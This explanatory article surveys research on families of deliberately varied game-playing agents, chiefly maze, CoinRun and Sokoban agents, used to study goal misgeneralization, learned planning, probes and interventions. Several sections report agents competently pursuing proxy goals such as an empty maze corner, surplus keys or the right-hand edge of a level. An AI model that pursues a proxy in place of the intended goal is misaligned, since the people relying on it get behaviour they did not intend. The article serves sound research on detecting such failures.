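# Families of deliberately varied agent checkpoints for testing when goals and planning are learned

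## Why researchers train sets of agents that differ in one respect

An agent family is a set of game-playing neural networks that researchers train in the same way except for one factor, such as where the reward is placed in the training levels, how much computation the network performs before each move, or how long it is trained. Researchers then compare the networks' behavior, and often their internal workings, to find out what goals the networks have learned and whether they plan their moves in advance. The main families date from 2019 onwards and play two simple games, a maze and the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban.

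A single trained agent provides little evidence about when goals or planning are learned, because several explanations can fit its behaviour. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained a simulated mouse to find a piece of cheese that was always in the top-right corner of its maze. When they put the cheese somewhere else, the mouse ignored it and went to the corner. The network may be heading for the corner, moving up and right wherever the walls allow, or getting as far as it can from its starting square. The researchers acknowledge that other objectives could explain what their agents do, but they needed only one plausible candidate for their argument.

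Further tests on the same agent can rule out some candidates. In CoinRun, a platform game, the same group trained an agent on levels where the coin always lay beside a wall at the right-hand end. They then made that wall permeable. The agent passed through the wall all 114 times it reached it, which favours "move right" over "move to the wall". But tests on a finished agent can't show when in training the habit formed, or whether other training levels would have produced a different one. To learn that, researchers have to train more agents or save copies of one during training.

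### How the agents learn

Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error. At each time step the agent receives an observation of the game, takes an action, and receives a number called the reward. The policy is the rule that turns observations into a probability for each possible action. Here a neural network computes the policy, and the network's adjustable numbers, called weights, determine the policy.

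Training adjusts the weights to raise the return, which is the sum of future rewards with later ones counting for less. Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019), in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, define it in the standard way:

Gₜ = Rₜ + γRₜ₊₁ + γ²Rₜ₊₂ + …

Langosco and colleagues set the discount factor γ, which is at most 1, to 0.999, so a reward 100 steps away still counts for about 90 per cent of its value. The network also outputs a forecast of its own return. The update makes an action more probable in similar situations if it leads to a higher return than forecast, and less probable if it leads to a lower one. This strengthens whatever computation produced the rewarded actions, and no term in the update refers to cheese or corners. When the cheese is always in the corner, a computation that finds corners therefore gets as much reward as one that finds cheese.

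A training run is one complete training of one network from one random initialisation. The seed is the number that fixes the run's random choices, so two runs with the same recipe but different seeds produce different networks. (The maze generator has a separate seed, which fixes the layout of a maze.) A checkpoint is a copy of the network's weights saved at one point in a run. The standard recipe in Langosco and colleagues covers 200 million time steps on 100,000 levels and takes about 30 hours on one graphics processor. Training fifteen agents this way would take about 450 hours, which partly explains why many comparisons rest on few runs.

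### The two games

The maze belongs to Procgen, a suite of 16 small video games that Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues introduced in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* to test whether agents can cope with levels they have never seen. The player is a mouse that moves up, down, left or right, and the only reward is for reaching the one piece of cheese. A program generates the mazes, in sizes from 3×3 to 25×25, with Kruskal's algorithm, which joins squares without creating loops, so exactly one route connects any two squares. The mouse's routes to the cheese and to the top-right corner start out the same, and the square where they split is called the decision square. The cheese can be anywhere in the original game, but Langosco and colleagues confined it to one part of the maze. Cobbe and colleagues trained a policy that could not see the screen, and it still averaged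 about 4 points out of a possible 10, which provides a baseline for other scores.

Sokoban is a puzzle about pushing boxes around a warehouse. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) describes a version in which the player moves around an 8×8 grid with walls and has to get four boxes onto four targets. The player pushes a box by walking into it, but cannot pull boxes, and a box won't move if a wall or another box is in the way. A box in a corner is therefore stuck, and the level is lost unless that corner is a target. A less obvious trap occurs when one box is next to a target at the mouth of a corridor and a second box and target are at the far end. Pushing the first box onto its target immediately earns a quick reward but seals off the second box. The agent gains 1 point for each box it puts on a target, loses 1 for each box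 it takes off, and gains 10 for finishing the level. It also loses a small amount at every step, which is 0.01 in Bush and colleagues' setup and in Guez and colleagues', but 0.1 in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024). Agents from different groups may therefore share an architecture but have been trained differently.

The levels come from a public collection with three grades of difficulty. Guez and colleagues made the harder grades by running a trained agent on fresh levels and keeping those it failed to solve in ten attempts. "Medium" and "hard" therefore mean hard for a network of this kind, which is not quite the same as hard for a person or a search program.

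### What the studies mean by a goal

The mouse that runs to the empty corner is the standard example of goal misgeneralization, in which an agent competently pursues the wrong goal in situations unlike those of training. Langosco and colleagues distinguish this from a failure of capability, in which the agent gets stuck or moves senselessly. The mouse finds its way through unfamiliar mazes well but goes to the wrong place. The researchers distinguish the intended objective (the cheese) from the behavioural objective, which is the one the agent appears to optimise. The corner is a proxy goal, something that coincided with the reward in training.

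They also give a formal test. Take a trajectory τ, the record of what the agent did in one episode. Perhaps an agent pursuing some reward R produced it. Nobody knows which R, so one averages over the candidates, weighting each by its prior probability η(R):

p_agt(τ) = Σ p_agt(τ | R) η(R)

The trajectory τ may instead have come from a "device", a fixed rule from observations to actions with no objective, and a similar average over devices gives p_dev(τ). A policy misgeneralizes its goal if it earns low reward in the new environment while p_agt(τ) exceeds p_dev(τ) on average. The test gave sensible results on a 20×20 grid. It assigned a probability of 0.9999 that an agent had produced the paths that ran straight to the goal's old position, and 0.07 for paths that wandered until they reached a memorised route. However, these paths were scripted imitations rather than the output of trained networks,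 and Langosco and colleagues say the calculation soon becomes intractable in larger environments.

So the maze studies use a cruder method: they place the two candidate goals in different directions and see which way the agent turns. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) does this at decision squares. In this working sense, a goal is whatever predicts the agent's choice when the candidates conflict. This definition does not require the network to represent the goal, and it allows an agent to have more than one goal. The network that Mini and colleagues studied went to the cheese in some mazes and to the corner in others.

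Even a correct reward does not determine which goal an agent learns. In another maze experiment, Langosco and colleagues rewarded an agent for reaching a yellow diagonal line, then offered it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. It went to the gem in 89 per cent of 102 trials. Colour and shape had predicted the reward equally well in training, so which one the network learned depended on the biases of the architecture and the learning algorithm.

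Langosco and colleagues name two necessary conditions for goal misgeneralization. Training must be varied enough to teach robust skills, and some proxy must track the reward during training but diverge from it later. They add that these conditions are not sufficient, so an agent trained under both can still learn the intended goal. A family of agents can help show when misgeneralization occurs, because researchers can weaken the link between proxy and reward by a different amount for each agent and see what each one learns.

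### What the studies mean by planning

Textbook definitions of planning usually require a model of the environment, which the agent uses to simulate possible futures and pick the action that leads to the best one. The Sokoban agents are model-free, meaning that nobody gives them such a model or a procedure for searching it. Guez and colleagues therefore defined planning by behavior. An agent that plans should handle new layouts, learn from relatively little data, and perform better with more time to compute. They measured the effect of extra time by adding thinking steps at the start of a level, during which the agent sees the board and computes but cannot move. They also considered a network that copies a planner almost perfectly, which their approach would count as planning.

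Bush and colleagues wanted evidence from inside the network because learned rules of thumb might produce the same outward signs as planning. They define planning as forming sequences of possible future actions, evaluating them by predicting their consequences, and acting under their influence. Taufeeque and colleagues instead define a plan as just a sequence of future actions, and search as generating several plans, estimating the value of each, and choosing the best.

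Two groups studied agents of the same architecture and drew different conclusions. Bush and colleagues saw something like a search running forward from the boxes and backward from the targets at once. Taufeeque and colleagues looked for a value attached to each candidate plan, did not find one, and concluded, with low confidence, that their agent does not search explicitly. Both groups agree that the network holds a plan and acts on it. The evidence is weakest on whether the agents evaluate candidate plans, and Bush and colleagues describe their observations of how plans form as qualitative.

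These are working definitions, like the definition of a goal. They specify what will count as evidence in a board game without settling what planning is in general.

### Probes and interventions

Evidence from inside a network means evidence about its activations, the numbers it computes while handling a particular observation. (The weights stay the same from one observation to the next once training has ended; the activations do not.) A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to predict some chosen concept from activations. The linear probes in Bush and colleagues take the activations g at one square of the board and compute a score for each class k,

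lₖ = wₖ · g,

where the vector wₖ is what the probe learns. One of their concepts is the direction in which the agent will next push a box off that square: up, down, left, right or never. If a probe gets this right long before the push happens, and a probe trained on the bare picture of the board does much worse, the network has probably worked the answer out already.

If a probe can read information from a network's activations, the network probably represents that information, but it may not be using it. Taufeeque and colleagues point out that this is a limitation of probes in general. Researchers therefore also intervene on activations, changing some of the numbers partway through the computation and watching what the agent does. Bush and colleagues add the trained classifier's vector wₖ to the activations at a square, so that the network represents, say, a push to the right there. Mini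 and colleagues copy activations from another maze where the cheese is elsewhere, or overwrite a single number by hand. If the agent's behaviour shifts in the direction the edit implies, the representation has a causal role in the behaviour. More recently, *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025) locates the plan directly in individual channels of a Sokoban network's hidden state, without a trained classifier.

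This kind of intervention shows what a representation does in the finished network, but not what caused the representation to form during training.

### Separately trained agents and snapshots of one run

Researchers have varied three factors to study that question. Langosco and colleagues varied the training levels, training fifteen maze agents with the cheese confined to top-right regions of different sizes. Guez and colleagues varied recurrent computation, using a network called the DRC that passes each observation through the same layers a set number of times before every move. Taufeeque and colleagues and Bush and colleagues studied the third factor, training duration, in Sokoban agents.

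The first two factors require training a separate agent from scratch for each condition, because researchers cannot change where the cheese lay during training once a network is finished. The resulting agents differ in more than the chosen factor, however. Unless the researchers fix the seed, each run starts from different random weights. Even with a fixed seed, the runs soon diverge, because an agent's moves determine which situations it meets and learns from next. Researchers therefore need several runs per condition before they can claim that the factor caused a difference, so that they can compare that difference with the spread between seeds.

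To vary training duration, researchers can save checkpoints during a single run and test each one, which takes less compute than training separate agents. Bush and colleagues did so every million steps for the first 50 million. These checkpoints share their initial weights and history, so differences between seeds cannot explain a change from one to the next. This makes them well suited to dating an onset, the point at which a behaviour or representation first passes a stated threshold. But all fifty come from one run, and another seed might reach the same point much earlier or later. Many things also improve together while a network trains. When a probe's accuracy and the benefit from thinking steps rise over the same stretch of training, one may cause the other, or both may result from the agent getting better at Sokoban.

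## 2019: Sokoban agents with different numbers of recurrent steps

Before 2019, researchers who wanted an agent to plan usually built planning into its design. The traditional approach is to learn a model of the game's rules and run a search procedure on it, but accurate models of complicated environments are hard to learn. Newer designs dropped the explicit model. They structured the network like a search tree, a set of simulated futures or a dynamic-programming calculation, and left the details to ordinary reward-driven training. Guez and colleagues at the AI company DeepMind tested whether a general-purpose recurrent network with no planning structure could learn to behave like a planner.

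The paper gives a reason for each of its three behavioural signs of planning. Sokoban has far too many layouts for a network to memorise, so an agent that solves new ones may be working out a solution to each. A planner should need fewer examples, because the rules of a game are easier to learn than the value of every position. Extra time should also help a planner, especially where a wrong move cannot be undone.

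### How the network computes a move

The network is the DRC, short for Deep Repeated ConvLSTM. An LSTM is a standard recurrent layer that keeps a memory, the cell state c, and produces an output h at every update. In a ConvLSTM, c and h are grids that match the board, with 32 numbers for each square, and the layer updates every square by the same rule from the 3×3 patch around it:

c_new = forget × c_old + input × candidate

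h = output × tanh(c_new)

The forget, input and output gates are numbers between 0 and 1 that the layer recomputes each time it runs. The forget gate sets how much old memory the layer keeps, the input gate sets how much of the new candidate value it adds, and the output gate sets how much it passes on.

A DRC(D,N) stacks D of these layers and runs the whole stack N times before each move. First an encoder turns the picture of the board at time t into a grid of numbers, i(t). The stack then starts from s(t−1), the cell states and outputs left over from the previous move. One internal tick updates the layers from bottom to top, and each layer receives its own previous state and the fresh output of the layer below. If f stands for one tick, the computation for one move is:

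s(t,0) = s(t−1)

s(t,k) = f(i(t), s(t,k−1)) for k = 1, …, N

s(t) = s(t,N)

After the last tick, the top layer's output and the encoded board go into a small final network, which produces a probability for each possible move and a forecast of the return.

A larger N adds computation without adding parameters because all N ticks use the same weights, while a larger D adds both because each layer has its own weights. The state also carries over from one move to the next, so the network can keep refining an earlier result as the player moves. Training encourages this because Guez and colleagues propagated the learning signal back through 20 environment steps at a time, which means that training can strengthen a computation for improving a move several steps later.

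Extra connections help information travel through the network. Every layer receives the encoded board at every tick, so no layer has to store it. A top-down skip connection sends the top layer's output to the bottom layer at the next tick. A 3×3 patch moves information only one square per layer update, so a signal needs nine updates to cross a board ten squares wide. To carry information across the board faster, pool-and-inject takes the mean and maximum of each layer's outputs over the whole board, applies learned weights to them, and gives the result to every square at the next tick.

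None of these additions was critical. Without pool-and-inject, the agent learned more slowly at first but reached the same final performance. Without the top-down connection, performance varied more between runs and ended slightly lower. The gates mattered more. A simple recurrent layer without them was unstable, while a gated layer with no cell state and half the parameters performed almost as well as the full ConvLSTM.

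### More layers or more ticks

Guez and colleagues trained five versions on Sokoban: DRC(1,1), DRC(2,2), DRC(3,3), DRC(9,1) and DRC(1,9). The last three all make nine layer updates per move, so comparing them shows whether it matters if those updates come from layers, ticks or a mixture. DRC(3,3) worked well on every game the team tried. DRC(9,1) learned more slowly at first but reached a similar final level, and DRC(1,9) did worse. Each learning curve averages five independent runs, so one lucky seed is unlikely to explain the differences.

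The three agents also differ in size, so the comparison doesn't establish that layers matter more than ticks. DRC(1,1) has 1.75 million parameters and DRC(3,3) has 2.04 million, or about 145,000 for each added layer. At that rate DRC(9,1) has about 2.9 million, while DRC(1,9) has no more than DRC(1,1). DRC(1,9) may have done worse because it had too few weights. Only DRC(1,1) and DRC(1,9) differ in ticks alone. The result does show that an agent can become very good at Sokoban with a single tick per move if it has enough layers and carries its state forward.

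The team also compared DRC(3,3) with other kinds of network, on unseen levels from the easiest, "unfiltered" grade:

| Network | Design | Parameters | Solved after 20 million steps | Solved after 1 billion steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DRC(3,3) | Three ConvLSTM layers, three ticks | 2.0 million | 80% | 99% |
| ResNet | Deep feed-forward network, no memory | 52.6 million | 14% | 96% |
| CNN | Smaller feed-forward network, no memory | 2.1 million | 25% | 92% |
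| I2A | Simulates futures with a learned model | 7.8 million | 21% | 84% |
| LSTM(3,3) | Three layers and three ticks, no spatial grid | 2.2 million | 5% | 74% |
| ATreeC | Shaped like a search tree | 3.3 million | 1% | 57% |
| VIN | Shaped like a dynamic-programming calculation | 0.06 million | 12% | 56% |

The LSTM(3,3) solved only 74 per cent of levels, although it has the same arrangement of layers and ticks as the best agent and slightly more parameters. Repeated computation is evidently not enough without the grid that ties each part of the memory to a square. The designs with planning built in scored well below the best agent, although I2A had scored 90 per cent in its original study, under different training conditions. VIN did much better on a task that suited it, a 32×32 gridworld where the agent only has to walk round obstacles to a goal. It solved 80 per cent of those levels after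 a million steps, against 30 per cent for DRC(3,3), but by ten million steps DRC(3,3) was slightly ahead, with 99 per cent to VIN's 97.

These scores are weak evidence of planning. The ResNet has no memory and still beat every network built to plan. It may plan within a single pass through its layers, and Bush and colleagues later reported some evidence of this. Most unfiltered levels also require little computation. The DRC(1,1) that Guez and colleagues used to create the medium grade solved about 95 per cent of them with one layer update per move and its memory wiped at every step. The harder grades allow larger differences between agents, because the best results within two billion steps were 99 per cent on unfiltered levels, 95 on medium and 80 on hard.

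### Fewer training levels and extra boxes

To test data efficiency, the team trained DRC(3,3) and DRC(1,1) on 900,000, 10,000 or 1,000 levels. They measured the generalisation gap, which is the share of training levels an agent solves minus the share of test levels it solves. With 10,000 training levels, the gap was 6.5 per cent for DRC(3,3) and 33.5 per cent for DRC(1,1). DRC(3,3) had the smaller gap even though it is the larger network, which one would ordinarily expect to memorise more and generalise worse.

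Agents trained on only 1,000 levels also did worse on their training levels than agents trained on more levels did on theirs. The researchers attributed this to exploration: a large set contains enough easy levels for an agent to progress gradually to the hard ones, and a small set may not. This makes the small-set results harder to interpret, because a low score can mean that the agent rarely found a solution to learn from. When the researchers instead trained both networks to imitate an expert, which removes the need to find solutions, the larger network still generalised better.

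All the agents had trained on levels with four boxes. On levels with seven, the success rate fell by 3.5 per cent for DRC(3,3) and 18.5 per cent for DRC(1,1). DRC(3,3) still solved more than 90 per cent of the seven-box levels.

An agent that works out a new solution for each board should produce results like these, but so should an agent that has learned better local rules about boxes and walls. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of ticks, because DRC(3,3) has more layers and about 290,000 more parameters than DRC(1,1), as well as more ticks, and uses roughly three times the computation.

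### Thinking steps and the dose of computation

Testing the effect of extra thinking steps at the start of a level requires only one trained network. Guez and colleagues tested five on the same 5,000 medium levels, and the extra steps improved performance by about 5 per cent. The paper shows the success rates with and without the extra steps only as curves.

Thinking steps are easy to confuse with internal ticks. The number of ticks per step, N, is part of the network's design, and the agent trains with it from the start. To change N, the researchers trained another agent. Thinking steps come after training and leave the weights alone. During each one the network receives the same board again and runs its usual N ticks, so five thinking steps mean different things in different agents:

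| Agent | Ticks per step | Extra ticks in five thinking steps | Layer updates per tick | Extra layer updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DRC(3,3) | 3 | 15 | 3 | 45 |
| DRC(1,9) | 9 | 45 | 1 | 45 |
| DRC(9,1) | 1 | 5 | 9 | 45 |

Thinking steps, ticks and layer updates all rise together within one agent, so finding out which of them determines the benefit of extra computation requires comparing agents. Bush and colleagues trained a DRC(1,9) and a DRC(9,1) for 100 million steps each and gave both five thinking steps on medium levels. DRC(1,9) solved an additional 0.8 per cent and DRC(9,1) an additional 5.3 per cent. DRC(1,9) had nine times as many extra ticks but gained far less, so the number of ticks predicts the wrong order. The two agents had equal numbers of thinking steps and layer updates, so neither count predicts a difference.

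Something other than the amount of computation must therefore explain the difference between them. DRC(9,1) has more parameters and was the better player to begin with, solving 94.2 per cent of unseen levels against the other agent's 84.9. A network that has learned a better procedure probably has more to gain from running it longer. There was only one run of each agent, so the difference could also be due to their random seeds.

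*Temporal Recurrence Favors Fewer Layers* (Anokhin, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2026) provides newer evidence on how computation accumulates. Its Sokoban agents, modelled on the DRC, make one pass through the layers at each environment step, with no repeated ticks. Only some carry their state from step to step. The researchers made the layers wider when they used fewer of them, to keep computation per step roughly constant. On the smallest budget, agents that carried their state did best with four layers, while the others needed eight and still scored much worse. On the largest budget, agents without carried state were still improving at 16 layers.

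Computation spread over several moves can apparently replace some of the computation within a move. Anokhin and colleagues trained probes to read the player's planned route from a two-layer and a four-layer agent. The four-layer agent's route was more complete at first, but the two-layer agent caught up within a few steps, and the two agents performed almost identically. ConvLSTM layers have built-in memory that may favour the agents with carried state, so the team repeated the comparison with simpler layers and found the same pattern. None of these agents repeats its layers on the same board, so the study doesn't show what the N in DRC(D,N) contributes.

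A DRC(3,3) agent performs nine layer updates for every move it plays. Taufeeque and colleagues give 30 moves as the median solution length for unfiltered training levels, which amounts to 270 updates. Five thinking steps add only 45, but they all come before the first move, when the agent cannot yet have made the level unsolvable.

### From the planning effect to planning

The planning effect is the rise in levels solved when an agent gets extra thinking steps. The researchers compared each network with itself on the same levels, so the extra steps caused the gain, rather than differences in training, size or seed. It is harder to explain what the network does with those steps.

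The agent might just need time to process the board. Its memory is blank at the start of a level, and DRC(3,3) makes only nine layer updates before it has to act. Pool-and-inject quickly spreads totals and peaks across the board, but it does not give a square the location of a distant box. More updates would let that information reach the square, and even a network that applied fixed rules of thumb might then choose better first moves. Since some early pushes are irreversible, a slightly better first push can keep a level solvable.

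Research on mazes outside reinforcement learning offers a more concrete alternative. In *Can You Learn an Algorithm?* (2021), researchers trained recurrent networks on small mazes and found that, without further training, the networks could solve larger ones by running for more iterations. *On Logical Extrapolation for Mazes with Recurrent and Implicit Networks* (2024) examined one such network and found signs of dead-end filling, a method that blocks off every dead end, then every new dead end this creates, until only the route is left. With more iterations, this method can solve larger mazes, but it never compares candidate routes or predicts where they would lead. Thinking steps could help a Sokoban network by giving it time for a similar process of elimination. That would count as planning if benefiting from extra time were enough, but not under Bush and colleagues' definition, which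 requires evaluating consequences.

Extra iterations help the DRC, but they do not help every recurrent network. *End-to-end Algorithm Synthesis with Recurrent Networks* (2022) describes "overthinking", in which a network's answers get worse as it keeps running. The networks that avoided it settled into a stable state and could run for more than 2,000 iterations. *Path Independent Equilibrium Models Can Better Exploit Test-Time Computation* (2022) proposes that networks gain more from extra iterations if they reach the same final state from any starting state. A DRC that benefits from thinking steps has therefore learned a computation it can repeat without performing worse. But a network can meet either paper's condition without considering future actions.

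The choice of test levels also affects the size of the gain. The team filtered the medium levels with the memoryless agent, which removed many that a network can solve without extra thinking steps. The medium levels are therefore useful for detecting the effect, but the gain on them is a poor estimate of how much thinking steps help on Sokoban levels in general.

In their abstract, Guez and colleagues claimed only that their agent shows "many of the characteristics" of a model-based planner, and the experiments support that. In their discussion, they went further and suggested that the networks "learn an algorithm for approximate planning" and work out a plan over many steps. Behaviour alone can't settle that claim about mechanism. Taufeeque and colleagues later complained that the 2019 paper never made precise what planning inside the network would mean. *Pacing Outside the Box*, a post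 about their replication, calls the effect "highly suggestive of planning", which seems about right for the 2019 evidence alone.

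## 2021 to 2022: Fifteen maze agents trained with different cheese regions

The Sokoban agents of 2019 differed in how much they could compute before each move. Langosco and colleagues kept the network the same and varied the training levels, to see how the location of a reward affects the goal an agent learns. Their maze experiment follows an idea published in 2020 by Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher. The first version of their paper appeared in 2021 and used the term "objective robustness failure" for what they later called goal misgeneralization. David Krueger then joined the project and proposed the comparison that produced the fifteen agents.

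For each agent, the game put the cheese on a random open square within the top-right n×n squares of the maze. At n = 1 the cheese was always in the corner, and at n = 15 it could be almost anywhere in most mazes. If the link between corner and cheese produces corner-seeking, agents trained with a larger n should go to the cheese more often.

### One recipe for every agent

Mini and colleagues, who later studied the agents, count fifteen networks, one for each region size n from 1 to 15, though the caption in the original paper gives sizes of 1 to 16. Each network has 3.5 million parameters and 15 convolutional layers, which apply the same small filters all over an image. It takes a 64×64-pixel colour picture of the whole maze and computes a probability for each of five actions (the four moves and standing still), along with an estimate of the return. Reaching the cheese earns 10 points and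 ends the episode.

The training algorithm is proximal policy optimization, or PPO. The agent plays 256 steps in each of many copies of the game, and the algorithm then goes over this experience three times. For each recorded action it computes r, the action's probability under the updated policy divided by its probability when the agent took it. It also estimates the advantage A, which is how much better the action turned out than the forecast. It then adjusts the weights to raise the average of

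min(r × A, clip(r, 0.8, 1.2) × A)

where "clip" replaces any ratio outside the range 0.8 to 1.2 with the nearest end of the range. Once a successful action has become 20 per cent more likely, making it more likely still brings no further gain from that batch. This keeps one lucky batch from changing the policy too much. A small bonus for unpredictable behaviour keeps the agent exploring.

The network design comes from an earlier system called IMPALA, but Langosco and colleagues left out its recurrent layers, so the agent has no memory. That should have little effect on its skill, since Cobbe and colleagues found that policies with and without memory do about equally well on the standard Procgen games. But it limits what the mouse can do when it finds the corner empty. If the way from the corner to the cheese leads back along the route the mouse came by, the mouse has to move towards the corner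 the first time it crosses a square and away from the corner the second time, although the picture is the same both times. A policy without memory cannot do this reliably. The mouse may reach the cheese eventually, because it picks its moves at random according to their probabilities, but it has no way to check the corner first and then search elsewhere.

Every agent trained for 200 million steps on 100,000 levels. Cobbe and colleagues found that agents overfit to small sets of Procgen levels and needed as many as 10,000 before they did as well on new levels as on the ones they had trained on. The maze agents had ten times that number, so they probably did not memorise individual mazes. Cobbe and colleagues also used 200 million steps, which they call an arbitrary choice that follows the custom for Atari games. The fifteen agents had the same amount of practice but may not have become equally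 skilled.

### How much of the maze the region covers

In a maze with sides of w squares, the region covers this share of the area:

min(1, (n/w)²)

The share depends heavily on w, and the mazes range from 3×3 to 25×25. Walls take up whole squares of the grid, so w is always odd and there are twelve sizes. Cobbe and colleagues describe the sizes as uniformly distributed, so the last column below weights all twelve equally.

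| n | 5×5 maze | 13×13 maze | 25×25 maze | Average over all sizes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4% | 0.6% | 0.2% | 2% |
| 3 | 36% | 5% | 1% | 16% |
| 5 | 100% | 15% | 4% | 30% |
| 10 | 100% | 59% | 16% | 59% |
| 15 | 100% | 100% | 36% | 81% |

Later researchers studied the n = 5 agent most. In the two smallest maze sizes, which make up about 16,700 of its 100,000 training levels, the cheese could be anywhere, so it is an easy mistake to say that the agent always found its cheese in the corner. In the largest mazes, 96 per cent of the area never held cheese.

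A larger region changes what the agent learns only if it puts cheese off the route to the corner. When the cheese is on that route, corner-seeking and cheese-seeking earn the same reward, and training cannot favour either. How often this happens can be worked out from the way the mazes are built. A maze of side w has k = (w + 1)/2 cells along each side, separated by squares that are either wall or passage. Because there are no loops, k² − 1 passages join the k² cells, which makes 2k² − 2 open squares besides the one where the mouse starts. The mouse starts at the bottom left. To reach the opposite corner it must cross at least 2(k − 1) passages and enter as many new cells, a total of 4(k − 1) squares. If the cheese is equally likely to be on any open square, the chance that it lies on the route to the corner is at least

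4(k − 1) / (2k² − 2) = 2/(k + 1) = 4/(w + 3)

A mouse that only ever ran to the corner would still get the cheese in two thirds of 3×3 mazes, at least half of 5×5 mazes and at least a seventh of 25×25 mazes. The 3×3 figure is exact because the route cannot wind in a maze that small. The two goals therefore conflict least in the small mazes that n = 5 covers completely.

At n = 2 the goals hardly conflict in any maze. The square diagonally next to the corner is always wall, so the cheese is either in the corner or directly beside it. A mouse heading for the corner either reaches the cheese or stops one step away from it. This fits Mini and colleagues' finding that the trained n = 1 and n = 2 agents did not pursue cheese outside the top-right 5×5 squares.

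From n = 3 upwards, real conflicts can occur even in large mazes. Two squares close together in the picture may be far apart by path, because a maze without loops may connect them only through a distant branch. The cheese can therefore be two squares from the corner while the decision square is near the start, and a mouse that takes the turning for the corner will usually miss the reward. So training at n = 5 penalises pure corner-seeking, but it never penalises ignoring cheese far from the corner in a large maze, because no training level has cheese there.

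### What else changes with n

The size of the region also affects how far the mouse has to walk. If there were no walls, the average distance from the start to the cheese would be

2(w − 1) − (n − 1)

for any n up to w. In a 25×25 maze that is 48 steps for n = 1, 44 for n = 5 and 34 for n = 15. Actual routes are longer because the passages wind. An untrained mouse moves more or less at random, so it will find nearby cheese sooner and start learning earlier. Shorter episodes also mean that more of them fit into 200 million steps, and the agent collects more rewards in total. Discounting adds almost nothing to this: a reward 48 steps away keeps 95 per cent of its value, and one 34 steps away keeps 97.

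The task gets harder in another respect as n grows. The n = 1 agent only needs to find the way to a fixed place and can ignore what the cheese looks like, while the n = 15 agent has to spot a small object in a 64×64 picture and work out a route to it from wherever the mouse is. An agent with an intermediate n may have learned to do this well only when the cheese is close, which would look much like a preference for the corner.

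When the n = 15 agent goes to the cheese more often than the n = 3 agent, the most obvious reason is the conflict between the goals, but the two agents also differed in how soon and how often they were rewarded and in how much they had to learn about cheese. To separate these explanations, researchers could, for example, run a control that keeps the cheese in the corner and varies the mouse's starting square, which would shorten the walk without making the corner a worse guide to the reward.

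### How often the agents reached the cheese

Langosco and colleagues tested each agent on mazes with cheese placed anywhere. Each episode earned either 10 points or none, so an agent's average score divided by ten is the share of mazes in which it reached the cheese. Scores improved as the training region grew, but the agents continued to use location as a proxy "until the region is quite large". The researchers found this somewhat surprising because the corner was by then an unreliable guide to the reward. They present the scores as a curve, without a table.

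The bottom of that curve should be well above zero. The bound of 4/(w + 3) averages 29 per cent over the twelve maze sizes, so an agent that ran to the corner and ignored the cheese would average at least 2.9 points out of 10. Only the part of a score above that level is evidence that an agent responds to the cheese.

Scores would rise with n even if no agent had learned anything about cheese outside its own training region. The test puts cheese anywhere in the maze, so as n grows, more of the test positions are ones the agent saw in training. These positions cover about 30 per cent of the test area for the n = 5 agent and 81 per cent for the n = 15 agent. If both agents always succeeded on familiar positions and did no better elsewhere than an agent that always runs to the corner, the n = 15 agent would still score far higher. The improvement with n therefore reflects both a change in what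 the agents pursue and an increase in how many test levels resemble their training.

Testing only on cheese outside the region avoids this problem. Mini and colleagues did this for n = 5, using mazes with a decision square and with the cheese outside the top-right 5×5, and the mouse reached the cheese in 71.4 per cent of them. The direct route to the corner does not pass the cheese in those mazes, so this is good evidence that the agent had learned an attraction to cheese that extends beyond the places where it had found cheese before. Although the n = 5 agent used location as a proxy, it had not simply replaced the cheese with the corner as its goal.

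The original curve records only the score, so it cannot show whether a mouse that missed the cheese went to the corner or got stuck on the way.

Another experiment in the same paper also has a proxy only loosely tied to the reward. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent in a maze containing keys and chests, where each chest takes one key to open and the agent is rewarded only for opening chests. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so an agent could do well by collecting every key it saw. The researchers then tested the agent with twice as many keys as chests. It went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half the keys were useless. Sometimes it spent the rest of the episode trying to collect the pictures of keys in its own inventory, shown at the top right of the screen.

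The researchers suggest that agents tend to pick up proxies that are easier to learn than the intended goal or that give more frequent feedback. Keys give more frequent feedback because an agent comes across them more often than it opens chests. The corner is easier to learn because it is in the same direction from the start in every maze, and moving towards it is useful in nearly every training level, even when the cheese isn't exactly in it.

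### Randomly placed coins in CoinRun

Langosco and colleagues ran a parallel experiment in CoinRun, the platform game in which their agent had learned to run right instead of going for the coin. They varied the share of training levels with a randomly placed coin and left the coin at the right-hand end in the others. They measured capability failures by how often the agent died or got stuck on ordinary levels, and goal misgeneralization by how often, on levels with randomly placed coins, it missed the coin and ran on to the end.

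Randomising the coin's position in just 2 per cent of training levels (2,000 of 100,000 under the standard recipe) greatly reduced goal misgeneralization, and doing so in more levels reduced it further. An agent that only runs right loses at most 2 per cent of its possible reward on such a training set, so even a small difference in reward can change what an agent pursues if training goes on long enough.

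An agent running right will pick up some coins by accident, so the researchers also worked out how often an agent would miss the coin if it could not see it. Even the agent trained with every coin at the end of the level missed it less often than that. It apparently had a slight tendency to go for coins, although it mostly ran right.

In the maze, corner-seeking was much harder to get rid of. In about a sixth of the n = 5 agent's training levels, the cheese could be anywhere in the maze. That is eight times the share of levels with random coins in CoinRun's 2 per cent condition, yet the agent still often passed the cheese by. A likely reason is that the CoinRun levels with random coins are the same kind of level as the test, so an agent trained on them faces nothing new. Langosco and colleagues list this as their one experiment in which agents saw the test environment during training. The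 n = 5 agent saw freely placed cheese only in tiny mazes, so to find it in large ones it had to extend the goal to situations where training had never enforced it.

The CoinRun comparison is better evidence than the maze comparison that the training levels caused the change in goal. One CoinRun agent trained with no random coins and another with 2 per cent, so 98 of every 100 levels had the coin in the usual place for both. Average run length and difficulty hardly change between the two, so they are unlikely to explain a large drop in missed coins. In the maze, by contrast, each step in n changes levels throughout the training set.

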